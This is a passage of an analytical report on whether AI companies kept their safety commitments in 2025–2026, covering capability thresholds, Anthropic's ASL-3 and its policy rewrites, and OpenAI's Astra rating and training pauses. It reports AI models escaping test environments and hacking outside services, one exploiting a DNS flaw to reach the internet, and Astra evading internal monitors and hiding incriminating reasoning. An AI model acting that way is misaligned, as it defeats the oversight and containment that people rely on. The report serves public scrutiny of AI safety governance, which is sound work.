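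OpenAI could have argued that it still had three years to deliver, because the pledge had no yearly schedule. It could also have counted safety research elsewhere in the company. Disbanding the team made both arguments much weaker. The pledge was also becoming easier to meet, since it was a share of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023 and the company's supply was growing quickly. But chips that could be used for safety research could also train or run a product, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell how they were being used.

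### What the kept promises had in common

Companies most reliably did what they already had a reason to do. All sixteen companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, which they also advertise. The three companies that most comfortably met the Seoul deadline had written their frameworks before it was set.

Membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, may also have helped. Its six members averaged 74.4 percent in the White House study, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. The forum publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments, and its members can see what the others are doing. But they are also among the richest and most closely watched companies in the field, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

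Setting a deadline for a specific deliverable got results, but it encouraged companies to deliver the minimum. The Seoul deadline led to a cluster of new frameworks, including one full of placeholders. Even the finished ones often left companies a lot of freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found that most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps such as pausing development, which makes those commitments very hard to break.

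Legal deadlines seem to have worked better than voluntary ones, at least for getting documents published. xAI missed its own deadline by more than three months, but it updated its framework on 30 December 2025, two days before California's transparency law took effect, and stated that the new version complied with the law. The next version, dated 30 June 2026, borrowed its terms from the EU's code of practice for AI models. The Future of Life Institute found that four other leading companies also published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance dates approached.

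Most of the promises that companies visibly kept, such as writing a framework, took staff time but did not delay a product. When keeping a promise would have delayed a release, as with the reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 and with xAI's limit on lying, the company released the model anyway.

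## What companies did when a threshold was reached

It is harder to tell whether a company has crossed a capability threshold than whether it has missed a deadline, because the company first has to decide whether its model has crossed the threshold, usually based only on its own tests. Anthropic and OpenAI faced that decision several times between May 2025 and November 2026. Their responses ranged from extra safeguards at launch to training pauses of a few weeks.

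### Why a threshold is hard to read

The clearest example is in biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests. A high score on these tests does not prove that a model is dangerous, so Anthropic was left in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity".

Anthropic ran a more realistic test with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. According to the model's system card, small groups of people spent up to two days drafting a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. The difference is large, but someone with a good plan would still be far from having a working weapon, and with so few participants the true effect could have been much smaller or larger.

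The nonprofit Active Site ran a laboratory trial from June to August 2025 in which 153 novices attempted tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants with AI models, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. Yet the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning it could have hindered novices or helped them substantially. They published in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, so even a clear result would have applied to models that developers had already replaced.

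### ASL-3 as a precaution

With results like these, it matters who has the burden of proof. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) placed it on the company. If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

Claude Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic could not show was below its threshold in biology. On 22 May 2025 the company released it under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released the same day, stayed at the lower level.

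ASL-3 had two parts. To prevent misuse, Anthropic used classifiers, which are programs that screen questions and answers in real time, to block detailed help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, it limited how fast data could leave its systems, so that copying such a large file would take a long time and staff would have a chance to notice a theft. It also required a second person to approve some kinds of access.

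This is the clearest case of a threshold working as intended, since Anthropic protected people against a danger it had not proved. However, the case did not test the pause clause, because Anthropic had the safeguards ready on release day. An amendment eight days earlier had made this easier by no longer requiring the security standard to stop some sophisticated insiders.

### A threshold for AI research

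Anthropic had another threshold for models that could speed up AI research. The worry is that each model would help build a better one, until people could no longer follow or control the process. In February 2026 the test was whether a model could fully do the job of an entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic.

Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold but warned that it was becoming hard to rule out that the model had reached it. The model passed most of the company's automated tests, so they no longer helped, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Anthropic also published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, which is roughly what the policy would have required if the model had been over the threshold.

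Publishing the report anyway was sensible. But the judgement relied on the opinions of Anthropic's employees, and outsiders could not repeat the assessment. Those opinions were also weak evidence for meeting a burden of proof that Anthropic had placed on itself.

### The determination of November 2026

By November the threshold was worded differently, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which had been in force since July. As Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), the policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the baseline rate. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the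 trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed.

This pace is even harder to measure than help with a weapon, because the baseline is a guess at what the pace would have been without AI assistance. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR reviewed an unredacted copy and calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. If the true baseline were 2 percent lower than Anthropic assumed, the factor would be 1.97/0.98, or about 2.01, and the pace would have doubled. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

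Anthropic's view changed over three versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it declared the threshold met, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

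In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Despite the apparent contradiction, both statements can be true because the system card covers one model and the filing covers the direction of the whole company.

A company has good reason to act on expectations, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. If it waits for proof of acceleration, it will act too late. But outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, or say how much acceleration it expected or when. METR had seen some of the forecasts but could not pass them on because of Anthropic's redactions.

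Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The news may have appeared in the prospectus because investors can sue if a prospectus omits an important risk.

Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. For this stage, the company plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for insider threats from people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' alignment. It aims for its internal testers to become better at finding jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards) than all the participants in its established bounty programmes combined. Anthropic recommends tougher measures for the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". In the filing, it promised only to evaluate the implications and report further.

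### OpenAI rates Astra "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

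OpenAI had not yet rated Astra, an upcoming model, as Critical when news of a Critical model broke in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI wrote only that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

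OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the actual rating on 1 September. Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 newer flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra did well there too, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it took over a computer when a well-protected browser on that computer opened a single file.

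OpenAI resolved its uncertainty about the cybersecurity threshold in 25 days, while the biological threshold has remained unclear for more than a year. Cybersecurity is easier to test because a company can safely let a model attack a real browser, whereas testing the biological threshold the same way would mean letting a novice make a real pathogen.

OpenAI concluded in the same document that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The model refused 91.5 percent of prohibited requests in tests with jailbreaks, up from 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had added other protections, including monitors that could stop suspicious activity, and initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

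*Safety overview* (OpenAI, 2026) disclosed a weakness in one of those layers, the company's internal monitors. Astra could sometimes evade them when testers told it to, and it was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI argued that Astra was also less likely to break safety restrictions. That may be true, but the evidence for both points came mainly from OpenAI's own tests. Under the framework, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees them.

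### Two training pauses

The summer's halt to training followed an accident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Astra was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It let each kind of work resume only after checking it.

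In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, models learn by trial and reward. OpenAI used the pause to isolate its research systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, which had not covered all training runs that used tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

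The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, when OpenAI restarted it under the new requirements. Some smaller experiments remained on hold after that.

In another escape less than a month later, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) traced the escape to a flaw in the handling of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September. Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that the next model, GPT-6.1, would probably be late.

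OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause but did not announce this until 23 October. It had tightened security again and barred frontier training from the live internet. By November it had a central system that could stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI twice stopped expensive work, though no law required it to. But it chose the conditions for restarting, and the second escape suggests that its August conditions were too weak. During the September pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI had already been following such a rule, outsiders would have had documentation to compare with its decision to restart.

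### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, twenty days after the threshold filing, Anthropic announced a delay of its own. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that the start of training moved from November to January.

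Other coverage made the decision sound broader. In the CNN story *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) described a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Such a pause would keep any finished models off the general market, whereas delaying training only postpones a model that does not yet exist. Anthropic did not withdraw the models it was already selling or stop its research in either version.

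Anthropic may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive and said no safety or security incident had prompted it. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work in recent months, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. It will also try a 14-day wait before using a much more powerful model to help develop the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

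Critics mostly thought the six-week delay was too little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay in which Amodei announced it as a step in the right direction. But in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he thinks that an international agreement is probably necessary and that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible to help bring one about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserted, with little argument, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

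Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading in a newly listed company is too little evidence that investors liked the delay, but they did not punish it. Anthropic may have lost some sales or part of its lead, but outsiders cannot yet measure either loss.

### Do thresholds bind?

| Date | Company | What prompted the decision | Response | Delay |
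| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Could not rule out the biology threshold | ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 | None announced |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | AI research threshold becoming hard to rule out | Judged Opus 4.6 below it, published a risk report | None announced |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Models hacked Hugging Face | Paused some training | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
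| August–September 2026 | OpenAI | Astra possibly, then definitely, Critical | Restricted work on Astra, added safeguards | Release 27 days after the first warning |
| September–October 2026 | OpenAI | Research model reached the internet | Paused frontier training | 11 days |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic | Expected research to accelerate past the threshold | Declared the threshold met, promised reports | None announced with it |
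| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic | Own decision, no incident | Put back training of the next model | At least six weeks |

Thresholds clearly influenced both companies, which took precautions they would not have taken if they had ignored their frameworks. Anthropic screened Opus 4 for a danger the model had not been shown to pose, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra more than three weeks before it was sure of the rating.

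But the clearest pauses did not result from the thresholds. OpenAI halted training after its models had escaped, and Anthropic's six-week delay went beyond what its policy required when the research threshold was met. The 10 November determination may have contributed to that delay, but Anthropic could also have chosen not to pause. The record so far is consistent with companies deciding case by case and treating their thresholds as one consideration among several.

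Astra's 27-day delay does not by itself show that OpenAI's framework worked. Defenders of the frameworks could call it a success, because a threshold is supposed to make a company build its safeguards in time to avoid a long stop. But delays would also be short if a company declared whatever safeguards it had to be good enough. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and its framework gave its own leaders the power to decide both.

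The hardest case would be a finished model that crosses a threshold while customers are waiting and the safeguards need another year. Neither company faced that choice in these episodes. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but that condition has no test. The review of the training delay is at least set for January, though the standard is again whether Anthropic itself is satisfied.

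## How Anthropic's pause commitment was made and withdrawn

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026, although its policy did not require it to. In September 2023, Anthropic had promised in that policy to pause if safeguards fell behind. It weakened the promise in stages and removed it in February 2026.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based its AI Safety Levels loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded half the time on tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build them faster than it could meet the safety rules.

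The policy also set out how a pause would start and end. Anthropic would test a model every three months and each time its effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better training methods) grew fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger early, with a sixfold safety margin. If a model triggered a test and the next level's security was not ready, training would stop. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and built the security for it. If the model had already reached the next level, staff would lock down the weights and executives would consider deleting them.

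Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained its first ASL-3 model, so that there would always be a further threshold in place. In a footnote on how to set the levels, it added that a catastrophic risk from its own language models would not be acceptable just because other companies' models posed one too.

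Anthropic reserved the right to revise the policy with its board's approval, but it expected most updates to be "incremental". It could imagine substantially loosening the policy only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would consult governments and make its case in public as far as possible. A reader in 2023 could expect the details to change, but had little reason to think ordinary commercial competition would end the pause commitment.

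### How versions 2.0 to 2.2 weakened it

Anthropic published version 2.0 in October 2024, along with a review of its first year. Anthropic admitted four lapses:

- It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some placeholder tasks without updating the policy, which the old wording arguably required.
- Some tests had left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as letting it reason step by step.
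- Its tests in one area had not been designed to provide the sixfold safety margin.

Anthropic judged that none of these four had added much risk, which is plausible. But it responded to three of them partly by changing the rule. It lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed tests, clarified the wording about updates, and dropped the fixed safety margin, which it did not know how to measure. It responded to the fourth, the weak tests, mainly by tracking its own work better.

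Some of the other changes in version 2.0 made the policy stricter. It placed the burden of proof on Anthropic, which later led the company to put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3. Another change made the policy looser. A model that reached the level of autonomy set in 2023 would no longer trigger ASL-3, only more testing and faster preparation.

The most important loosening was in a footnote to the second version of the policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, traces how that version turned the 2023 emergency exception into a much broader competitor clause, which no longer required a rogue state. If any leading developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall danger, including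 from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The changelog for 2.0 did not mention this clause and described the update as keeping the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Version 2.1 followed in March 2025, seven weeks before Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model. Anthropic dropped the promise to define each safety level before reaching the one below it, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. Instead, it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Anthropic had partly kept the original promise by describing two more advanced thresholds in 2.1, one for help to state weapons programmes and one for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, but it had not worked out the safeguards. In version 2.2 it still planned to explain ASL-4 "in a future update", but it never did.

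The amendment in version 2.2, on 14 May 2025, changed a few words of the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded all sophisticated insiders, whom Anthropic defined as people who had access to the systems that process model weights or could request it. Among employees, the standard therefore covered only those who could not easily reach the weights. Anthropic reasoned that a biological attack was more likely to follow from a jailbreak that spread among many users than from a theft by one of a few employees. Anthropic did restrict insiders in practice, but it narrowed the written standard eight days before first having to meet it.

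By then a pause had also become more of a last resort. If ASL-3 safeguards were not ready, executives could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Anthropic had dropped the promise about finances and committed only to "set expectations with internal stakeholders" that pauses might happen. But the core commitment remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) and version 2.2, which both opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would still stop training a model if it matched the capabilities of one whose security was not ready, and would delete the weights if nothing else worked.

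### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February. The company now kept two lists of safety measures, one of what it planned to do whatever its rivals did and one of what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk of catastrophe low. Most of the demanding measures went on the second list.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Version 3.0 |
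| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopping | "we commit to pause the scaling" (1.0) | On the industry measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| Future safeguards | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" (1.0) | A specific list of controls is "overly rigid" |
| Status of the safeguards | "Required Safeguards" (2.2) | Roadmap goals are "not hard commitments" |
| Competitors | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if a rival is reckless (2.2) | Anthropic will delay if it has a clear lead, or if rivals are demonstrably safe |

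Anthropic gave up its promise to put stronger protections in place before more dangerous models. The clearest example is security against theft by hostile states, which version 2.2 required for the most advanced AI research threshold and version 3.0 only recommended to the industry. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it was already using, and it promised to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against its models helping with chemical and biological weapons.

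Anthropic also removed the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to do an entry-level researcher's job. Earlier that month, it had struggled to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached this threshold. Anthropic avoided little by removing it, although the timing looks bad. Crossing the threshold would have required security that Anthropic already had and a written argument much like the risk report it had just published.

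Anthropic replaced the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that it would grade itself on. It can change the goals, but will try not to make them easier simply because it is failing to meet them.

Anthropic also promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the models on sale and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. It must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are just as dangerous, the report must also describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on the policy.

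Outside experts must review a report if it covers a "highly capable" model (one that crosses the remaining AI research threshold) and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete text and can publish their criticism, within the limits of confidentiality. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, and under version 3.0 it also decided whether both conditions were met.

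What is left of the pause clause is in an appendix on competitors. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. If a rival adopts a better safeguard at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay.

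These clauses reverse the default when Anthropic knows little about its rivals, as it admits will often happen. Under version 2.2, it had to keep its safeguards unless it concluded that someone else was being reckless. Under 3.0, it can go ahead unless it has good evidence that it is well ahead or that everyone else is being careful. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that might be relaxed to weaker ones that might be strengthened.

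### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explained the rewrite by pointing to unclear thresholds, slow governments and safeguards that no company could build alone.

The biology tests had shown real uncertainty about thresholds. But the previous version of the policy already had a rule for uncertain cases, and Anthropic considered its use of that rule with ASL-3 a success. The uncertainty may have weakened the case for others to act, but it does not explain why Anthropic should no longer have to prepare its own safeguards.

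Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a better argument about incentives. If admitting that a model has crossed a line could halt the business, people inside the company will be tempted to find that it hasn't. November 2026 fits this view, since Anthropic declared its top AI research threshold met when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. But a company can make such a declaration more freely because so little follows from it.

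Anthropic wrote that the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had yet to gain meaningful traction there. That was a fair description of early 2026, although in the same announcement Anthropic counted new laws in California, New York and the European Union among its policy's successes. Williams and Freund reply that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for it. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved governments to act. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause would instead have made Anthropic look alarmist in that political climate, while rivals attracted its investors and recruits. Nobody has tried a lone pause, so neither side has evidence. In any case, Anthropic's 2023 promise did not depend on government action.

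As evidence that some safeguards are too hard to build alone, Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which grades the security of model weights from level 1 to level 5. RAND had found that level 5, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. But for its most advanced thresholds, Anthropic's new policy recommends that the industry reach roughly level 4, which is easier to achieve. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had called its required safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning", though it had not yet defined the higher ones.

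Karnofsky saw no realistic way to secure the weights against states within about two years without something close to a pause. He may well be right. If so, Anthropic was about to be able to build models it could not protect, which is the situation the pause clause was written for.

A worry about competition lay behind all these reasons. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". The competitor clause in version 2.2 already allowed Anthropic to respond if it did arise. Version 3.0 added the freedom to cross a dangerous threshold before any competitor did. Mowshowitz makes this point in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and it is the strongest evidence that the rewrite did more than spell out an existing exception.

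### Was it a breach?

Nobody disputes that Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure. The argument is about what it had led people to expect.

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, says that Anthropic employees told him "on more than a dozen occasions" that the policy bound the company in advance, like Ulysses having himself tied to the mast before he could hear the Sirens. According to Habryka, some also said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect itself against state-backed hackers. These conversations were private, but Mowshowitz also quotes a public exchange from the policy's early days. When a critic complained that the policy left it unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that anyone who had read the document should know this.

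Hubinger has since said he was defending the clarity of the lines, not claiming that they would never move. The wording of the exchange is consistent with this. He also says people should now put less weight on such policies, because they were supposed to lead to regulation, which has become much less likely.

Anthropic's official statements are harder to explain away. In 2023 the company told the British government that the policy consisted of protocols "that we are unilaterally adopting". In February 2026 Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn and said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

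Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, considers version 3.0 an improvement but accepts that the company's early text and its employees' statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this "pretty poor judgement" and includes himself in the criticism. He agrees with Habryka in general but thinks the Hubinger exchange is a poor example.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, made more specific charges to Thomas. He said Anthropic had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas expected that Anthropic had used them to dismiss critics in some cases. He thought the policy had helped recruitment somewhat, though less than earlier talk of Anthropic not pushing the frontier of AI. He rejected the third charge, saying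 the policy had been meant to make regulation easier by showing that such rules could work.

Thomas also recalled that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, thirteen months before that version was released. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 came out in between, and both repeated the public commitment in their opening lines. The early discussion does not mean the change had been decided, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the rewrite only shortly before its release. But during those months, outsiders were relying on a promise that people inside the company were openly considering dropping.

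Karnofsky defends the withdrawal by arguing that rigid promises do harm when the people making them know too little to choose them well, because a company can end up bound to do something that helps nobody. He has also asked for specifics about who promised what to whom, and has seen few. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how favourable the political environment would be by now. Williams and Freund were rather negative about 3.0 at first but became more positive. They argue that honouring the clause would have left Anthropic behind, while keeping it and invoking the exception would have tempted the company to understate how much risk it was adding, so dropping the clause openly was better. Their argument assumes that Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, which they already believed.

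Even Habryka thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy, which he calls obviously unworkable, but he wants the company held responsible for making the promise. The two sides therefore agree more than they appear to, since both think the company should have said something different in 2023.

In version 1.0, Anthropic said that competitors' behaviour was no excuse for going ahead without the required safeguards. It reversed this in October 2024 with a footnote saying that it might lower the safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly. Readers could still expect that Anthropic would not be the first to go ahead without them, but version 3.0 broke that expectation. Unlike the change in the footnote, Anthropic made this one openly, with reasons, and before the advanced thresholds came into play.

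### Four more versions in five months

Anthropic revised the new policy four times between April and July 2026. Two of the changes gave outsiders more power or information. Version 3.2, in April, allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an external review of a Risk Report and required that the Trust approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, in July, requires Anthropic to disclose where it has cut something from a public report.

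Version 3.4 also reduced what most employees can see of the Risk Reports. Under 3.0, all staff with regular clearance received the complete reports. Now at least 200 employees do, and the rest receive a version with minimal cuts. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The change matters because the company had presented its staff as a check on misleading public reports.

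Anthropic also changed two danger thresholds. In May, version 3.3 replaced the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. A model previously met it if it could "significantly help" a well-supported team, but now it must be able to stand in for one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work. A model that made an expert team much faster but could not replace its leading scientist might have met the old threshold and would not meet the new one.

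The upper AI research threshold changed three times in 2026:

| Version | What counts as crossing the threshold |
| --- | --- |
| 2.2 | Effective compute grows as much in one year as in two average years from 2018 to 2024 |
| 3.0 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at competitive cost, or progress is twice as fast as expected without AI's help and the trend "could lead" to more acceleration |
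| 3.4 | As in 3.1, but progress must also be twice the fastest sustained pace seen without much help from AI, and more acceleration must seem "likely" |

In Version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 computing power for the largest models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year, with better algorithms adding a factor of 2.8 and improvements after the main training a factor of 3. Multiplied, these give about 35, so two years' progress in one meant 35 × 35, which Anthropic rounded to a thousandfold increase. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this fixed historical benchmark with an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

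A hypothetical case illustrates the July change. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half of last year's pace, but AI tools kept it at last year's pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, which meets the doubling test in 3.1. It does not meet the test in 3.4, because progress is no faster than it was last year. Anthropic explained that it wanted the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which a steady pace does not represent. That is a reasonable explanation, but the change also made the threshold harder to cross. Four months later, Anthropic declared that the harder threshold had been met.

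In version 3.1, Anthropic also made explicit that it remained free to pause even where the policy did not require it. By version 3.4, it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. The delay announced in November was consistent with that wording, but proceeding without a delay would have been too.

### How the roadmap goals have fared

The case for version 3.0 depends heavily on whether public goals can achieve what the pause clause was meant to achieve. Karnofsky believes that a company works hardest towards ambitious but achievable targets, and that the old requirements for the highest levels were so unrealistic that they distorted Anthropic's planning.

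The early record is good but limited. On 2 April 2026, 37 days after the new policy took effect, Anthropic reported that it had met two goals. It had launched its "moonshot" research projects, which look for unconventional ways to protect its systems from the best-resourced attackers. It had also finished an internal report on how changing its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the goal of launching the projects with harder, more detailed goals for the projects.

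Both goals were relatively easy. Launching a research project is much simpler than getting results from it, and outsiders cannot read an internal report. When Anthropic updated its policy page at the end of May, it listed no other goals as completed or missed. The original list also included the better jailbreak testing and the searchable records of AI development, which would show much more about whether the approach works.

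Anthropic grades itself on all of this, although it has to report missed goals in its Risk Reports. Williams and Freund suggested that it could have promised minimum staffing or spending for the roadmap, which would have been cheap and easier to check. Anthropic made no such promise, even though most of the safeguards it plans for the AI research threshold are goals from this roadmap.

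## Rule changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and on military use

Anthropic drew the most criticism for weakening its safety framework, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have rewritten theirs too. The new versions cover some risks better than the old ones. They also leave the companies more freedom to decide, once a model exists, what counts as safe enough.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and models acting on their own. OpenAI would rate a model low, medium, high or critical on each, before and after safeguards. It could release a model only if the ratings after safeguards were medium or lower, and develop it further only if they were high or lower. OpenAI's leaders made these decisions, and the board could overrule them. The rules made no exception based on what rivals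 did.

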